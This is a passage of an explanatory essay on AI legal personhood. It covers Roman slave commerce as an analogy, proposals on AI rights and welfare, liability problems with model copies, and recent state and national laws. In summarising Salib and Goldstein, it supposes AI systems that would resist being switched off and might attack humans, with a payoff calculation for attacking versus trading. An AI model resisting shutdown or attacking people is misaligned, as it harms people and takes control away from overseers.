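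Historians disagree about how closely this resembled a modern company. *Early elements of the corporate form* finds limited liability and the other main features of a corporation in businesses built around a slave. *Incomplete Organizations* disagrees, because the business's creditors had no first claim on its assets. If the owner went bankrupt, the wool merchant had to compete with the owner's other creditors.

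Lawyers have proposed something similar for software. SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* compares trading programs with Roman slaves, since both count as things that cannot sue or be sued. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* discusses Ugo Pagallo's suggestion that robots could have their own *peculium* without becoming legal persons. Anyone who dealt with such a robot would know how much money was available to meet its obligations. The law would have to protect that money from the operator's other creditors, which Roman law failed to do.

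The limit on the fund caused disputes even then. According to Zwalve's *Callistus's Case*, a creditor named Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus in AD 222 whether he could sue a slave's owner for more than the *peculium*. The woman with the ulcer would have the same question if the renewal software had a fund of $50,000 and her injury had cost $200,000. But Callistus had made a contract with the slave and could have asked about the fund beforehand. Few patients could judge whether $50,000 was enough, and a pedestrian run over by a robot has made no contract. A cap that suits traders is therefore a poor rule for injuries. Surrendering the AI system that caused the injury would not help either if the operator kept a copy.

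The Roman rules show that the law can hold owners liable for a skilled agent's decisions without making the agent a legal person, and can increase that liability as owners give the agent more authority. They are no guide to how to treat the agent. Owners could beat their slaves, sell them and separate them from their children, and courts generally accepted a slave's evidence only if it was given under torture. The business arrangements also relied on a slave's hopes and fears. A slave might work hard to build up the *peculium*, the fund his owner let him manage, because he hoped to buy his freedom with it. A program that receives a fund has no such reason to look after it unless someone has trained it to.

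Roman commerce worked well enough for owners and creditors, but it terribly wronged the enslaved people who conducted it. So AI systems' ability to do professional work profitably without rights is no evidence that they don't need rights.

### Three proposals for AI standing

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against giving AI systems legal personality. They accept that legislators could make software a legal person, as they did with companies, but think this would be morally unnecessary and legally troublesome. Owners could use an artificial person to escape liability, and its victims would have trouble holding it to account. Bryson and her colleagues consider these dangers more important than AI systems' own interests, which they regard as very uncertain.

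Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reach a similar conclusion from neuroscience in *The Rights Monster*. They argue that human-like rights require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and has good and bad experiences. In their view, present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and even a conscious one would lack the right kind of unity because it works more like a swarm than an individual. They would register every AI system, keep it under the control of a human and require its decisions to be readable in court. They would also have developers choose the designs least likely to be conscious.

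One warning about giving AI company-style rights is that almost any right would lead to more, until humans lost power. The history of companies partly supports this. Companies have owned property and made contracts for centuries without gaining the right to vote, but in 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not limit their independent political spending. Property rights can therefore lead to influence over laws, even if nobody intended them to.

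#### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems some rights would make humans safer. They imagine powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Humans would have reason to switch such a system off, and it would have reason to stop them. The two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

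Salib and Goldstein would change the incentives by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A system could then profit from trading with humans year after year, and would lose that income by attacking. Suppose an attack would gain it 10 units once, while peaceful trade would gain it 2 units a year. If the relationship has a probability *p* of surviving each year, the expected total from trade is 2/(1 − *p*). The system would gain more from trade at *p* = 0.9, where the total is 20 units, but more from attacking at *p* = 0.5, where the total is only 4.

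These figures are invented. A system that its developer will soon replace may not expect to benefit from next year's trade, so the proposal works better if the system cares about its successors or can leave them its property. The proposal also does nothing for safety if a system has no goals beyond its task, which may be true of software that renews prescriptions. A right to make contracts would not make an AI system a director or a doctor, so a legislature could accept the whole proposal and still reserve both offices for humans.

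#### Systems that may have interests

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues are more concerned with what humans might do to AI systems. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), they argue there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have interests that matter morally, because they will be conscious or have robust agency (roughly, setting and pursuing their own goals). They do not claim that any current system is conscious or has such agency. They ask AI companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

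The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a dilemma that would arise if experts could not agree on whether a system deserved full rights. If people grant the rights, they may sacrifice human interests for a system with no inner life. For example, a firefighter might save two servers and let a human die. But refusing rights to a system that does deserve them may be equivalent to slavery or murder. Schwitzgebel advises against building systems whose moral status is so doubtful. That is sensible, though commercial pressure gives a company a strong incentive to convince itself that its own product's status is clear.

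Protecting an AI system's interests would not require giving it a professional office. Animal welfare laws protect a dog from cruelty without making it eligible to sit on a company board, and British law lets a company be a director although nobody thinks a company can suffer. If the three-post system turned out to have interests, it might need limits on how its owner could alter or delete it, which a medical licence would not provide.

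### Whether equal standing would cure the defects

Suppose a legislature gave equal standing to an AI system that serves on a company board, manages money and provides medical care. The system could hold any office open to a human, patients and shareholders could sue it by name, and nobody could remove it without the usual hearing. It would still be software that its owner could copy and its developer could change.

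If each copy of an AI system were a legal person, owners could easily avoid paying victims. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them and put very little money in each. For example, a company with $10 million might renew prescriptions through 100 copies of its system, one of which causes a patient $2 million of harm. If the company is a single legal person, the patient can recover everything. If each copy is a separate legal person with $100,000, she can recover only a twentieth of her loss, although the business still has $10 million in total.

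Copies also make the same mistakes. If one defect makes all 100 copies cause $2 million of harm each, the losses total $200 million. Even when the company is a single person, $10 million covers only a twentieth of that. Insurers normally rely on accidents happening at different times, and a shared model removes that protection.

Zucca would put most of the pressure on the developer, which is best placed to prevent a shared defect but pays for only a small part of the harm under present rules. He compares the developer to a bank that makes loans and sells the risk to investors. Financial rules require the bank to keep at least 5 per cent of that risk, but he calculates that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the losses its customers couldn't pay. Ordinary capital rules may not help much. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in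 200. If a shared defect is likely only once in 500 years, a firm could meet that standard without setting aside anything for it, and preventing the defect would not reduce the capital the firm must hold.

His remedies are to add up liability across all the entities that one owner controls, and to make developers pay for defects in their models and hold enough capital to do so. These proposals are sound, but they hold the firms behind the AI person responsible, so a legislature could adopt them without creating the AI person.

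Boards would have a similar problem with copies. A human can hold only one seat on a board, but if the law treated each copy of a model as a separate person, nine copies could fill a nine-seat board. Shareholders would then have elected nine directors who all held the same opinion.

Updates would make it unclear which versions of an AI system a sanction covers. If a regulator banned a system for careless prescription renewals and the ban covered only the current version, the developer could release a new one with a trivial change. If the ban covered every future version, the developer would have no reason to fix the fault. Regulators never face this choice with a doctor, because she is plainly the same doctor when she retrains after a suspension.

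A developer can also change how an AI system makes decisions while it holds office. An employer can threaten to fire a human director before a merger vote, but it cannot directly change her opinion of the merger. To make an AI director independent, the law would have to stop its developer from altering it, which would also prevent the developer from correcting a dangerous fault.

Owning property might give an AI system something to lose, as Salib and Goldstein hope, but fines would deter it only if losing money changed its behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving a trading system its own account, fining it each time it broke a trading limit, and checking whether violations fell as the fine rose. A positive result would be useful, but the next round of training might remove the effect.

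Giving software the right to a hearing could be dangerous. During a 30-day wait for a hearing, a doctor who renews 20 prescriptions a day would renew 600, while software that renews 500 a day would renew 15,000. A regulator could suspend the software in the meantime, as it can suspend a dangerous doctor. But engineers need to switch software off whenever they suspect a serious fault, so the right would be overridden each time and would give the system little protection.

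### Laws against AI personhood

American legislators have mostly tried to settle the matter in advance. Idaho denied AI systems legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI from its definitions of "person", "human being" and "life", according to Orrick's tracker. The law's sponsors cited AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

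Ohio's House Bill 469 would forbid AI systems to be company officers, directors or managers, and would also bar them from marriage, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469*. Representatives introduced it in September 2025, but it was still in a House committee in April 2026, and it will lapse at the end of December unless the legislature passes it. If it became law, it could conflict with Delaware's plan for companies that an AI agent manages. Courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal management, so the AI manager of a Delaware company might still be able to do business in Ohio.

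Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 to ban AI personhood, but the bill then stalled. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, had said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). In June he told HPPR that he might bring back some of his AI proposals (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

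Many of these legislators reasonably want to stop companies from blaming their software, but the wording of a bill can make the wrong person responsible. A Missouri bill would make the "owner or user" responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). A patient who renews her own prescription through an app is a user, so a careless court might hold her responsible for her own injury. The state's chamber of commerce also complained of unclear definitions, though it was mainly worried about lawsuits against developers.

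Rost accepts that no present AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he objects that the laws have no expiry date and no procedure for considering new evidence. Looking into the reasons behind them, he found that Ohio's sponsor had appealed to the belief that God made humans in his image, and that a Washington bill listed AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Rost suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again, or a compulsory review if a scientific body reported a major change. Legislators would seem to lose little by adding either, since both would keep the present rule on liability.

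Argentina has presented its plans as a move in the other direction. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill for "non-human corporations" run by AI. The bill would still require a human administrator to oversee each company, and the company would have to pay for any damage its AI caused, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that a human promoter would have unlimited liability. An injured customer could therefore be better off than under Delaware's proposal, which normally protects the owner's wealth outside the company.

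In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. The EU has since placed its new duties on developers and deployers, and no European law creates an electronic person.

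A government can refuse to recognize AI as a person and still give authority to software. Utah declared in 2024 that AI could not be a person, and less than two years later it let an AI system start renewing its residents' prescriptions.
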